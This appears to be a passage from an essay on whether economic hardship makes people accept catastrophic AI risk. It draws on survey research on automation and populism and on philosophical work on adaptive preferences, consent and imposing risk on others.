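Even when a danger is familiar, fear of it may not lead to political action. In the paper's focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A frightened worker who takes a training course but never writes to her representative could easily seem to tolerate the risk.

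In experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that warnings about extinction did not reduce concern about AI's present harms. This is consistent with the message test. People may rank extinction below jobs when they have to choose, but hearing about one danger need not make them care less about the other. A campaigner could talk about both to a worker who fears redundancy.

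### A question about accepted risk

None of these surveys asks people how much catastrophic risk they would accept from AI, so none can show whether people in hardship would accept more. The closest questions set safety against innovation or speed without saying how large the danger is. A better question would state both the danger and the benefit:

*Suppose a company can build an AI system that would double everyone's income within ten years. There is a 1 in 100 chance that it would kill everyone on Earth. If nobody builds it, life will go on much as it is now. Should the government let the company go ahead?*

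Interviewers would repeat the question with other odds, such as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20 and 1 in 4, in a random order. Because everyone would hear the same *p* and the same benefit, differences in their answers would be better evidence about *L* than ordinary polls are. Someone who says yes at 1 in 100 and no at 1 in 20 considers extinction between 20 and 100 times as bad as the doubled income is good. Doubling income is a useful benefit to offer because, with the log utility in Jones's model, it adds the same well-being at every income. If extra money matters even more to the poor than log utility implies, they might accept more risk without valuing their lives any less.

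The pattern of answers would help distinguish the four attitudes. A risk-tolerant person should say yes at low odds of disaster and no at high ones. An indifferent person should say yes at any odds, even if the system would raise incomes by only 1 percent. A person who wants destruction should find the offer more attractive as the odds of disaster rise. The electrician might also say yes every time, because he does not believe the stated odds. Interviewers would therefore have to ask separately how likely people think an AI catastrophe is.

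Two variations would test explanations from the economic models. In the first, half the respondents could be told that the company's owners would receive most of the new income. If poorer people accept the risk only when everyone shares the gains, their acceptance depends on a promise that most of them currently doubt. In the second, the danger could fall on the respondent alone. If a mother would risk her own life to double her income but refuses when her children could die too, she still has a lot to lose.

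The survey would also need better measures of hardship than household income. It could ask whether people expect their lives to improve, how likely they are to lose their job or home, and where they stand on the social ladder now compared with five years ago. Those answers would distinguish lasting poverty from recent loss, which seem to affect risk-taking differently.

An ordinary poll would include too few people in lasting hardship. If they make up one adult in ten, a sample of 1,400 would include only about 140 of them. Suppose 20 percent of people in hardship would accept a given risk, compared with 15 percent of other people. Researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. They would have to look for many of the people in hardship outside the usual online panels, since someone who is sleeping in a car or has lost their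 internet connection is unlikely to fill in surveys.

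## From threatened work and status to populist politics, and where it turns on AI

Fear of losing a job to AI can affect policy only if it changes what people do, such as how they vote. Research on earlier automation suggests that threatened workers tend to move towards populist parties, especially on the right. Whether this would make governments more careful with dangerous AI depends on whom populists blame. They could describe the corrupt elite as the companies that build AI, or as the officials and scientists who want to restrain those companies.

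### Robots and the populist vote

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared 3,108 American counties to see whether industrial robots had helped Donald Trump win the 2016 election. They estimated each area's exposure by combining its 2011 mix of industries with the number of robots each industry had added nationally by 2015. An area with many car workers therefore counted as highly exposed even if its own plants had bought no robots. They then measured how much the Republican vote share had changed since 2012.

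A county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots swung towards Trump by 1.3 percentage points more than a county at the 25th. The gap shrinks to about 0.4 points after allowing for unemployment, education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states. Areas with many robots may also have suffered other misfortunes, so Frey and colleagues also estimated the gap using each area's industries in 1980, long before those misfortunes, and found it to be about 0.9 points.

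These effects are small, but the election was close. Using the 0.9-point estimate, Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if robot use had barely grown between 2011 and 2015. Her margin in Pennsylvania would have been a hundredth of a percentage point. If we repeat the calculation with the 0.4-point estimate, Clinton gains only Michigan and Trump still wins. Robots probably changed some votes, but the claim that they decided the election depends on which estimate one trusts.

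County results also cannot show whether the people who changed their vote had lost work to robots, such as a welder, or were affected indirectly, such as the owner of the café where he ate lunch. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied both individual voters and district results in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They found that exposure to robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties.

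A later paper, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), estimated each person's exposure from the jobs someone like them would probably have held before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. Using earlier jobs matters because a displaced machinist who now drives a taxi would otherwise seem unaffected. Greater exposure was linked to more support for the radical right, even after controlling for hostility to immigrants, status threat, cultural traditionalism and globalisation.

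The 2019 paper suggests how exposure might lead to such votes. According to Anelli and colleagues, more exposed people thought worse of their economic conditions and well-being, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. This combination of hardship and powerlessness is close to economic despair.

Thomas Kurer's research points instead to fear. He followed individual workers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain as they stayed in or left routine jobs, such as clerical or assembly work. In *The Declining Middle*, he found that the workers drawn to conservative and right-wing populist parties were those who still had routine jobs and feared social decline. Their support faded once they left those jobs, even when they ended up worse off. IFOW's summary of the published study, also titled *The declining middle*, describes their vote as a way of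 protecting their status rather than a response to actual hardship.

If Kurer is right, a bookkeeper who expects software to replace her is more likely to vote for populists than one who lost her job to software three years ago. This counts against despair as the main cause of populist voting, since the second bookkeeper has more reason to despair. She may have stopped voting, in which case she would not affect AI policy through elections.

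### How falling status could lead to populism

Many threatened workers choose the right even though left-wing parties usually offer them more money, and income losses alone do not explain this. Gidron and Hall argue that these voters also want respect. A man who feels that his standing has dropped may punish the government in office, as he might after a pay cut. He may be drawn to promises of national greatness because being French or American is a source of pride that does not depend on his job. He may also turn against immigrants or other groups that he thinks have overtaken him.

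Gidron and Hall used 2009 surveys from 15 democracies to test whether people's sense of their own social status is linked to how they vote. Among people with the same income, education and type of job, the predicted chance of voting for the populist right was about 6 percent for those who placed themselves medium-high on the social ladder and about 11 percent for those who placed themselves medium-low. Support did not drop at the very bottom of the ladder, although Gidron and Hall had expected it to peak a few rungs higher, among people who still had some status to defend. Fear of losing status therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

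They also found that between about 1990 and 2014, the felt status of men without a college education fell relative to the national average in ten of the twelve countries with data. By 2014, women with the same level of education rated their own status higher than the men rated theirs in five of those countries, including the United States and Germany.

Gidron and Hall's evidence has two weaknesses. They used the ten-point scale that Anderson found unreliable, though random errors in people's answers would usually hide a link with voting rather than create one. They also could not follow the same people over time, and people who already despise the government might feel disrespected for that reason. They acknowledge that their associations cannot establish causation.

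### The dispute over the 2016 Trump vote

The best-known argument about status and populism is Mutz's (2018) account of Trump's first victory, *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*. Mutz tracked the same Americans from 2012 to 2016 and found no sign that people who had lost jobs or seen their incomes stagnate moved towards Trump. She attributed his support to a sense of threat among dominant groups, as white Americans became a smaller share of the population and the country seemed to be losing its economic supremacy.

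The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed her data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018). He found that economic interests and status threat were too entangled in her single-year survey for anyone to estimate their relative importance. He also concluded that her data on the same people over time were consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status threat.

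Much of the disagreement between Morgan and Mutz is about how to classify voters' support for fewer imports, less immigration and a tougher policy towards China. Morgan counts these views as at least partly material interests, since Trump told workers that such policies would improve their economic position. Mutz counts them as signs of status threat, meaning that voters are defending their group's place.

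Mutz (2018), in *Response to Morgan*, defends her classification with earlier research on trade and immigration. A person's industry and skills only weakly predict their opinion of trade. People judge trade mainly by what they think it does to the country, and those judgements are closely linked to national pride and to attitudes towards other racial groups. This is good evidence that few voters work out what a tariff would do to their own pay. But the machinist may care about the country's factories for economic reasons even if his own job is safe, and neither "self-interest" nor "status threat" describes that concern well. Fiorina (2024) notes that researchers may disagree about whether the same variable is cultural or economic.

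Mutz could also have missed some economic effects. *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* points out that she studied one candidate in one election, and that her economic measures covered changes over only four years. A man whose factory closed in 1998 and whose pay never recovered would show no new hardship between 2012 and 2016. *Who Is Left Behind?* measures people's income relative to other people's, and links a fall in relative income to voting for the populist radical right. It distinguishes this from getting poorer, because someone's pay can rise while they slip down the ranking. Economic and status explanations overlap when relative income falls, and a lasting decline of this kind is closer to economic despair than a single bad year is.

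Mutz and Morgan do agree that voters' own views on trade and immigration barely changed between 2012 and 2016, but that voters saw the 2016 candidates as much further apart on these issues than the 2012 candidates had been. Many people already disliked trade deals, so Trump did not have to persuade them. A politician could likewise win votes by opposing AI companies without changing anyone's opinion of AI, since most Americans already think the technology is moving too fast.

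### What workers stand to lose besides pay

Studies of robots and trade apply to AI only by analogy. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India directly about AI. The polling organisation More in Common ran the survey in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, the AI company where Jacobs works.

Jacobs sorted 6,224 of the respondents by what they valued most about their jobs. A third chose purpose, which included learning and contributing to society, while 26 percent chose pay and benefits, 23 percent the company of other people, and 17 percent status. The proportions were similar at every income level. He then compared the groups' views of politics, holding age, income, education and several other factors constant.

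The table gives his results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An average of zero is close to the typical respondent's answer. The lower rows show how much each attitude changes when a person's expectation of harm, or of losing their job, rises by one standard deviation. The questions about dismantling institutions and a rigged system went only to British respondents, and the analysis includes 1,498 of them.

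| Attitude | Pay | Purpose | Community | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief that AI will harm national politics | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| Average wish to dismantle political institutions (UK) | +0.06 | −0.12 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Average belief that the system is rigged (UK) | +0.08 | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| *With more expected harm to jobs in one's industry:* | | | | |
| Belief that AI will harm national politics | +0.41 | +0.54 | +0.51 | +0.48 |
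| Wish to dismantle political institutions (UK) | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| Belief that the system is rigged (UK) | +0.21 | +0.23 | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| *With a greater expected chance of AI taking one's own job:* | | | | |
| Belief that AI will harm national politics | −0.08 | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.30 |

Workers who valued their jobs mainly for pay were clearly the most pessimistic about what AI would do to politics. On average, they also had the strongest wish to dismantle political institutions, but only the gap between them and the purpose group, 0.18, is statistically clear. That gap is modest, since a random worker from the pay group would be keener to dismantle institutions than a random worker from the purpose group about 55 percent of the time.

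Education made a bigger difference. British graduates scored 0.28 lower than non-graduates with the same income on the wish to dismantle institutions. High-income Britons were much less likely than low-income Britons to think the system was rigged, but the two groups did not differ clearly in wanting to dismantle it. The education gap resembles the finding in the Need for Chaos research that American men without a degree were more likely to be Rebuilders.

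The more harm people expected AI to do to jobs in their industry, the more pessimistic they were about its effect on politics, and this increase was steeper among those who worked for purpose, community or status than among those who worked for pay. Jacobs argues that they have more to lose, because a government can replace a nurse's salary but not her sense of being needed. By his figures, purpose-driven workers become more pessimistic than pay-driven ones once the harm they expect is slightly above average. Status-driven workers start out so much less pessimistic that they would not catch up with pay-driven workers at any realistic level of expected harm, which fits poorly with the idea that threatened status causes the strongest reaction.

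The sharper reaction also appears only in opinions about AI. For the beliefs that the system is rigged and that institutions should go, the differences in slope between pay-driven workers and the other groups are too small to distinguish from chance. Similar wording in the questions about industry and politics may also have inflated the effects on opinions about AI, because a person who dislikes AI may give a low mark to everything related to it. Jacobs accepts that this partly explains the size of the effects but argues that it cannot explain why they differ between groups.

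The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where people who thought AI would probably take their own job were less worried about its effect on politics. Jacobs found that many of them expected their industry as a whole to gain. Among those who expected AI to replace their job, 54 percent of status-driven workers and 23 percent of pay-driven workers thought it would be good for the availability of work in their industry. A designer who uses AI every day may expect her present role to disappear and a better one to replace it. This resembles Mutz's point that people judge trade more by its effect on the country than on themselves, although here the wider group is an industry.

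Jacobs also asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to quit. One in five workers refused even 120 percent of their current salary. The share was 23 percent among those who worked for purpose and 14 percent among those who worked for pay. Cash payments might therefore leave some displaced workers aggrieved even if they were no poorer. But status-driven workers accepted the lowest offers. Jacobs suggests they would use the money to start a business or find a more prestigious job, so losing a particular job may hurt them less than Gidron and Hall's account implies.

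Like most research on populism, the survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show causation. Angry people may expect the worst from AI, or expecting the worst may make them angry. The comparison also leaves out 1,128 people who were not working, and they are probably among the most likely to feel economic despair.

### Where the anger goes

People who lose their jobs to a technology don't always blame it, but British workers who lost out to machines between 1811 and 1813 did attack them. Frey and colleagues argue that they had reason to, because output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 14 percent and working hours grew longer. Most workers could not vote, so they petitioned Parliament and smashed looms.

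Voters in parts of the United States with many robots moved towards a candidate who talked mainly about trade and immigration. Americans also had complaints about machines. In a 2017 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 58 percent wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, and 85 percent favoured restricting machines to dangerous work. But no leading candidate blamed robots. Voters can choose only among the culprits that politicians offer them, so it matters for AI whom or what politicians blame.

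If a laid-off claims adjuster blames the AI companies, she has reason to expect little benefit from their products (a low *B* in the earlier formula) and to distrust their safety promises (a high *p*), so she should support slowing AI. If she blames experts, she may think that scientists invent dangers to gain power, which lowers her *p*. If she blames regulators, she may accept that AI is dangerous but think that any agency would end up serving the companies. That lowers *e*, the share of the danger she thinks a policy would remove. Only the first belief clearly leads her to support safety rules, even though her hardship is the same in each case.

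Workers can also blame a group that has nothing to do with AI. If politicians persuade a worker that immigrants took her job, her anger may have no effect on AI policy.

### Populist politicians on both sides

In 2025, several prominent American populists targeted AI companies. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley fought the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, said she had not known it was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Governors and child-safety groups had also objected, so the result cannot be attributed to populists alone.

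Some of them were concerned about catastrophe as well as jobs and children. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit their most advanced systems to federal testing for risks including the loss of human control. In October, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Bannon, who often attacks experts, signed a statement alongside Hinton and Bengio, two of the most eminent experts on AI. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support.

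On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has focused his criticism on the billionaires who own AI companies. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on new data centres, so that democracy could catch up with the technology and its benefits could reach more than the richest people. He has also said he worries about humans losing control of AI. Sanders and Bannon agree on little else, which suggests that hostility to AI companies can fit both left-wing and right-wing populism.

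Other politicians on the populist right cast the supporters of safety rules as the elite. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, officials should consider whether the regulation would benefit the public or the company. In October, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that suited it.

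This argument is populist in form because it pits ordinary people and small businesses against a powerful insider. But Vance and Sacks had both been technology investors, and their speeches are not evidence that people in hardship want fewer safety rules. Republican voters seem largely unconvinced. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, most of them wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The share was much lower than among Democrats, perhaps because the argument had some effect or because Republicans like regulation less.

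Republicans are only a rough stand-in for populist voters. Jacobs asked people in all four countries which party they would vote for, and found no clear link between fear of losing one's own job to AI and choosing a right-wing or populist party. Among people who worked for purpose or status, those who expected AI to do more harm to jobs in their industry were less likely to choose such a party. A rise of one standard deviation in expected harm went with odds about 18 percent lower in the purpose group and 13 percent lower in the status group.

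That is the opposite of what one would expect from the robot studies. One possible explanation is that AI threatens different people. In Jacobs's survey, 40 percent of white-collar workers thought that AI would probably replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. Graduates in white-collar jobs may turn left when they fear being replaced, even though manual workers threatened by robots turned right. Another possibility is that party allegiance affects expectations, and people on the left have become more worried about AI for political reasons. The voting measure is also broad. People in high-income households had about 58 percent higher odds of choosing a right-wing or populist party than those in low-income households, which suggests that the measure includes many comfortable conservatives as well as discontented voters.

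### Data centres and threats against AI companies

Disputes over data centres show that people with very different politics can act together against the AI industry. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that residents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Of the local politicians who publicly opposed large projects, 55 percent were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre complex after protests about its demand for water and electricity.

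The residents' main complaints are about utility bills, water, noise and land. They may be angry at technology companies and still have no opinion on whether AI could kill everyone. Their campaigns could slow dangerous AI by making computing power scarcer, but a company can build in the next county or abroad instead. A settlement that lowered electricity bills might satisfy the residents without making AI any safer. Developers could also win over a poor town with such an offer more cheaply than a rich one, although the Swiss experiment with compensation suggests it would not always work.

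A few people have gone further than protest. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices because of an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI, a group that campaigns against the development of AI smarter than people. The group's main concern is extinction, so the incident shows that fear of catastrophe can produce a grievance of its own. It is poor evidence that economic hardship drives hostility to AI companies, and it doesn't show whether most people in hardship would accept the risk of catastrophe.

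### Whether aggrieved people welcome AI as a weapon

Some aggrieved people might want AI because it threatens the present order. A man who has watched bankers and lawyers prosper for thirty years while his town declined might enjoy the thought of software taking their jobs. He might even hope that the upheaval will bring down the government. Such a person would support fast AI development out of resentment, regardless of what he expected to gain from it.

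Jacobs's survey gives little support to the idea that people who want to tear down institutions see AI as the means. If they did, the workers keenest on dismantling institutions should have been hopeful about AI's effect on politics. The pay-driven workers, who were the keenest, were the most pessimistic about it. Group averages can hide individuals, though, and a minority of British workers may both want to dismantle institutions and be hopeful about AI. Jacobs does not report whether the people who most want to dismantle institutions are more or less pessimistic about AI than others, a comparison that could help find this minority.

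Status-driven workers who expected AI to take their jobs looked the most relaxed about it. As a group, they were also the most confident of finding another job just as good. They look more like people who expect to profit from change than aggrieved people who want revenge on those above them.

Some weaker evidence points the other way. Americans who scored high on the Need for Chaos trusted Elon Musk more, though this may have had nothing to do with AI. In Jacobs's British sample, people who expected AI to harm their industry had a slightly stronger wish to dismantle institutions. This suggests that people may turn against the political system because of AI, which is different from wanting AI to destroy it.

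A survey could separate these attitudes by asking people whether they would welcome AI replacing highly paid professionals, and whether they would still want it if their own families faced the same danger. Resentment of the rich might lead someone to say yes to the first question, but it gives no obvious reason to say yes to the second. A catastrophe would also harm people whom the respondent does not resent.

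## Whether acceptance given in hardship can justify a risk to everyone

Suppose a woman on a very low income, who knows the odds, says she would accept a 5 percent chance of human extinction for the prospect of a decent life. A government might treat her answer as consent, meaning permission that makes it legitimate to expose her to a danger when doing so would otherwise wrong her. Philosophers disagree about whether her poverty weakens that consent. Even if it doesn't, she cannot consent on behalf of her neighbours.

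### Preferences shaped by deprivation

One reason to discount her answer is that deprivation may have shaped what she wants. The philosopher Jon Elster (1982) calls the result an adaptive preference in *Sour grapes*, which takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Wanting something unattainable is painful, so people may stop wanting it without noticing. A government that then withholds the thing because nobody seems to want it is relying on a preference that its own policy may have produced.

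Elster separates this process from learning. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have discovered what city life offers, or may only have got used to it. If moving back would reverse the preference, he probably just got used to it. Elster suggests that utilitarians could give more weight to the preferences of people who have experienced both alternatives. By that standard, an engineer who has known both a good salary and unemployment is unusually well placed to compare them.

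Adaptive preferences also differ from wishful thinking, which changes how people see their situation. A man who persuades himself that AI is safe because it is his only hope is thinking wishfully, and has lowered *p*. If he instead tells himself that a long life isn't worth having anyway, he has adapted his preferences and lowered *L*.

Martha Nussbaum judges preferences partly by their content. As Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Nussbaum calls a preference adaptive when injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit leads someone not to want a basic opportunity on Nussbaum's list. The first is the ability to live a life of normal length, so indifference to extinction would be a clear candidate for an adaptive preference.

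But deprivation can also make people less willing to accept a risk. According to Robeyns, Amartya Sen worried that people who are badly fed and housed learn to take pleasure in "small mercies" and report being content. Contented people have more to lose, so this adaptation would make them refuse the gamble. If officials discount poor people's acceptance of a risk because poverty has distorted their wishes, they should be equally ready to discount poor people's refusal.

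Preference laundering is a proposal for correcting such distortions. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) describes it as leaving some of people's wishes out of a collective decision, ideally for reasons based on their own deeper wishes. One of his examples is a driver who won't wear a seat belt, although all his plans depend on staying alive. A law that makes him wear it serves those plans. Similarly, a father who would accept a risk of extinction may also want his daughter to grow up, and a government could ignore the first wish out of respect for the second.

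Elsewhere in the same book, Goodin argues that people judge their own interests badly when a choice involves adaptive preferences, probabilities or the distant future. A gamble on extinction can involve all three. He thinks public officials often judge better in such cases because they have no personal stake. But every official has a stake in human survival, and comfortable people misjudge small probabilities too. If governments laundered preferences consistently, they would have to set aside many rich people's opinions about AI as well as poor people's.

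### Exploiting need

A person may know what she wants and still be in no position to refuse an offer. If a boat owner demanded a drowning man's house in exchange for rescuing him, the demand would be wrong even though the man would be sensible to agree. This is exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of someone's lack of alternatives. A government that left people in poverty and then cited their willingness to gamble on AI to justify the risk would be acting much like the boat owner, especially if it could have relieved the poverty safely.

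Canada has faced a related problem with assisted dying. In 2021 it extended eligibility to people whose natural death was not reasonably foreseeable. In *Decision-making in injustice*, Wiebe and Mullin (2023) describe a person with severe chemical sensitivities who received an assisted death in 2022, after a two-year fight for housing that would have made the condition tolerable. BMJ's *Hoping for MAiD* (2026) reports that Rosemary Kayess, an expert on a United Nations committee, challenged the Canadian government about the "so-called choice" of people who lacked money, work and services. In *Assisted dying, disability and voluntariness under social injustice*, Braun argues that such requests are not voluntary enough when the suffering comes from an injustice the state is responsible for and could remedy.

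Wiebe and Mullin agree that the conditions are unjust but not that the people in them lack autonomy. Many understand their options, appreciate the consequences and persist in a choice they think is better than continuing as they are. Refusing their requests leaves them in the same conditions. Wiebe and Mullin therefore want governments to reform the conditions and assess these requests like any others.

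### The case for taking people at their word

Serene Khader, whose work Robeyns also discusses, counts a preference as adaptive only if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that hinder flourishing, and the person would probably not have formed it in better conditions. Accepting a 5 percent risk of death may not meet the first condition, since miners and deep-sea fishermen accept danger to support their families.

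Khader warns that observers may blame someone's psychology for what is really a lack of options, overlook that the person is giving up one good thing to get another, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. A care worker who accepts the AI gamble may value a long life as much as anyone, but see no other way to get treatment for her son. It would be paternalistic to overrule her for her own supposed good on the grounds that poverty has confused her.

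Some evidence suggests that adaptation is real. Tania Burchardt studied British people born in 1970 and found that, among 16-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. But David Clark, reviewing research on poorer countries, found only limited evidence that adaptation is widespread. Neither studied attitudes to a risk of death.

Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* that adaptive preferences are troubling because they depend on influences hidden from the person. A man who says he would accept the risk because he has so little has named the influence himself, so it is not hidden. Khader recommends talking with people before concluding that their preferences are adaptive. An interviewer could ask this man whether he would still accept the risk if he had a secure income. If he says no, he wants the income,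 and his acceptance is a poor reason to build the dangerous system.

The case against paternalism is persuasive when a choice affects only the person who makes it, as when someone requests an assisted death. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who had refused to take the risk, and respecting the care worker's judgement about her own life does not give her authority over theirs.

### When a risk falls on other people

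The simplest rule, that no one may endanger others without their permission, would be unworkable, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Driving through a town slightly raises the residents' risk of death, so any resident could forbid it. The driver could in turn forbid the residents to heat their homes with coal. Hansson calls the result a "society of stalemates".

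*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two possible solutions. One is that a risk violates people's rights only above some threshold. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Robert Nozick doubted that a theory that forbids stealing even a penny could justify ignoring small probabilities of harm. The other solution is to accept that the right against risk-imposition is not absolute.

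A 5 percent chance of death is probably above the threshold, wherever that lies. Road accidents kill roughly one American in 8,000 each year, so the gamble is about 400 times as dangerous as a year of traffic. A society could therefore forbid the gamble and still allow people to drive.

Hansson starts from a right not to be endangered by others and asks what could override it. He argues that a benefit to society as a whole is not enough, because a factory's neighbours might bear all the danger while other people got most of the profit. Requiring each danger to benefit everyone exposed to it would rule out driving. He therefore considers whole systems of risk. Drivers endanger one another but all get to drive, and someone who lives near one factory may use the products of another.

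A system can benefit everyone and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society, while the upper class lives in safety. To exclude such cases, he permits a risk only if it is part of an equitable system that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

AI development doesn't clearly meet this standard. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes a cleaner to a risk of death, and she has no comparable freedom to endanger its shareholders. Like most of the poorest Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll, she may expect AI to do her more harm than good. She could be mistaken, but Hansson's view is that the people imposing the risk have to justify it to each person exposed. Her poverty gives her a stronger claim to a share of the benefits, but it doesn't make risking her life easier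 to justify.

Hansson's argument also casts doubt on calculations like Jones's, which rely on averages. If a seat-belt law saves 100 lives a year on average, it will save roughly that many in practice, because there are so many accidents. Nobody can rely on averages in the same way for a nuclear war, or for human extinction, which could happen only once.

### One hundred people and a 5 percent chance

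Suppose 100 people live on an island with a machine that would greatly raise everyone's income but has a 5 percent chance of killing them all. Thirty of them, mostly poor, would switch it on, and seventy would not. Switching it on would kill five people on average, including 3.5 of those who refused. If people could take the gamble separately, as Bostrom's heart patient can choose surgery, the thirty could go ahead without endangering anyone else. But the machine kills everyone or no one, so one group has to accept the other's choice.

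Under majority rule the machine stays off, by 70 votes to 30. If a recession made 21 of the 70 desperate enough to change their minds, the machine would be turned on by 51 votes to 49, and 49 people would face a 5 percent chance of death against their will. Majority rule would also give the machine's owner a reason to let living standards fall.

A vote also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Harsanyi asked what people would choose if they knew how many would end up in each position but not which position would be theirs. Suppose that, after allowing for the risk, the machine is worth 15 units of well-being to each of the thirty and −5 to each of the seventy. The average is +1, so people choosing this way would switch it on. John Rawls assumed that people would not know the odds either and would make the worst position as good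 as possible, so they would leave the machine off if they counted death as the worst position. Both theories rely on hypothetical consent, but the seventy have actually refused.

If every islander had a veto, one objection would keep the machine off even if the other 99 wanted it. Vetoes would also block much safer projects. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a project, all 100 would agree only 37 percent of the time. With 1,000 people, the chance of agreement would be about 4 in 100,000. A veto would also leave the thirty in hardship.

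The thirty could instead compensate the seventy. By Jones's log formula, avoiding a 5 percent risk of death is worth about $480,000 to someone with 40 years left to live and average American consumption. Paying all seventy that amount would cost each of the thirty $1.12 million. The same formula gives only about $92,000 for someone living on $10,000 a year, so compensation based on it would make endangering poor people much cheaper.

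| Rule | 30 want the machine, 70 refuse | 70 want the machine, 30 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Off | On, endangering 30 people against their will |
| Individual veto | Off | Off |
| Supporters pay $480,000 to each person who refuses | On only if each supporter can pay $1.12 million | On only if each supporter can pay about $206,000 |

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often cite compensation as part of what justifies a useful but risky activity. Factory owners can compensate a neighbour after an injury, but the thirty would have to pay in advance, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk harm beyond what people could realistically repair, which would rule out the machine even if the thirty could afford the payments.

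The seventy could also pay the thirty to give up the machine. If the gamble is worth $20,000 to each of the thirty, this would cost each of the seventy about $8,600. The thirty would gain as much as they expected from the machine, and nobody would face the danger. This could work when people want the machine because they are short of money, but not when they want a cure that doesn't yet exist.

Agreeing to one gamble is also different from agreeing to a series. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) gives the example of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. At the islanders' 5 percent,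 it would be more likely than not after 14.

Fewer than thirty might vote for the machine, because people may answer differently when they are deciding for everyone. Goodin argues that voters tend to set aside private wishes, partly because one vote rarely decides an election, so people vote mainly to take a moral stand. On mid-twentieth-century figures, the risk of dying gave a 40-year-old Indian reason to discount future benefits by 2.15 percent a year, compared with 0.4 percent for an American of the same age. A benefit 30 years away would keep 53 percent of its value for the Indian and 89 percent for the American. Goodin thinks this private reason for impatience has no place in public decisions, because society continues after individuals die. A shorter life expectancy may therefore be a good reason to gamble with one's own future but not with everyone's.

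### Destructive wishes

One of the thirty might want the machine because it could kill the others. Goodin would not count this wish. Following Harsanyi, he argues that people take one another's wishes into account out of sympathy, and that sympathy cannot oblige anyone to help a sadist. Most rights instead let every wish count but forbid certain outcomes.

Rights are a more practical safeguard than discarding votes cast for bad motives. Officials can't see why someone voted for the machine, and a right not to be killed protects the seventy whatever the reason. A government with the power to discard such votes might also call its angriest critics malicious and discard theirs. Goodin objects that counting a degrading wish disrespects its targets even if the wish never prevails. That is a good reason for politicians not to appeal to such wishes, but a weak reason to inspect voters' motives.

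A wish for different political and social institutions deserves a hearing. The Rebuilders in the Need for Chaos research mostly thought that existing ones were beyond repair. A laid-off steelworker who wants to replace the government and break up the banks has a political aim, which other voters may defeat but shouldn't ignore. One way to tell this aim from malice is to ask whether he would be satisfied if the institutions changed and nobody was hurt. If so, he doesn't need a catastrophe, but if he would be disappointed, he wants to see other people ruined.

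Many people's wishes are mixed. A man who hopes that AI will put bankers out of work may want to see them suffer, but he may also believe that their pay is unjust. That complaint deserves an answer. Someone who no longer cares whether they live or die wishes nobody any harm. Their indifference gives others a reason to help them, and at most it removes only their own objection to the machine.

### When better-off people impose the risk

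The people building advanced AI are mostly well paid, and many of the executives and investors who decide how fast it is developed are rich. Häggström compares them to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas AI executives have asked few, if any, of the eight billion people they may be endangering. As in his reply to Bostrom, Häggström wants the public's democratic consent, though he accepts that giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress.

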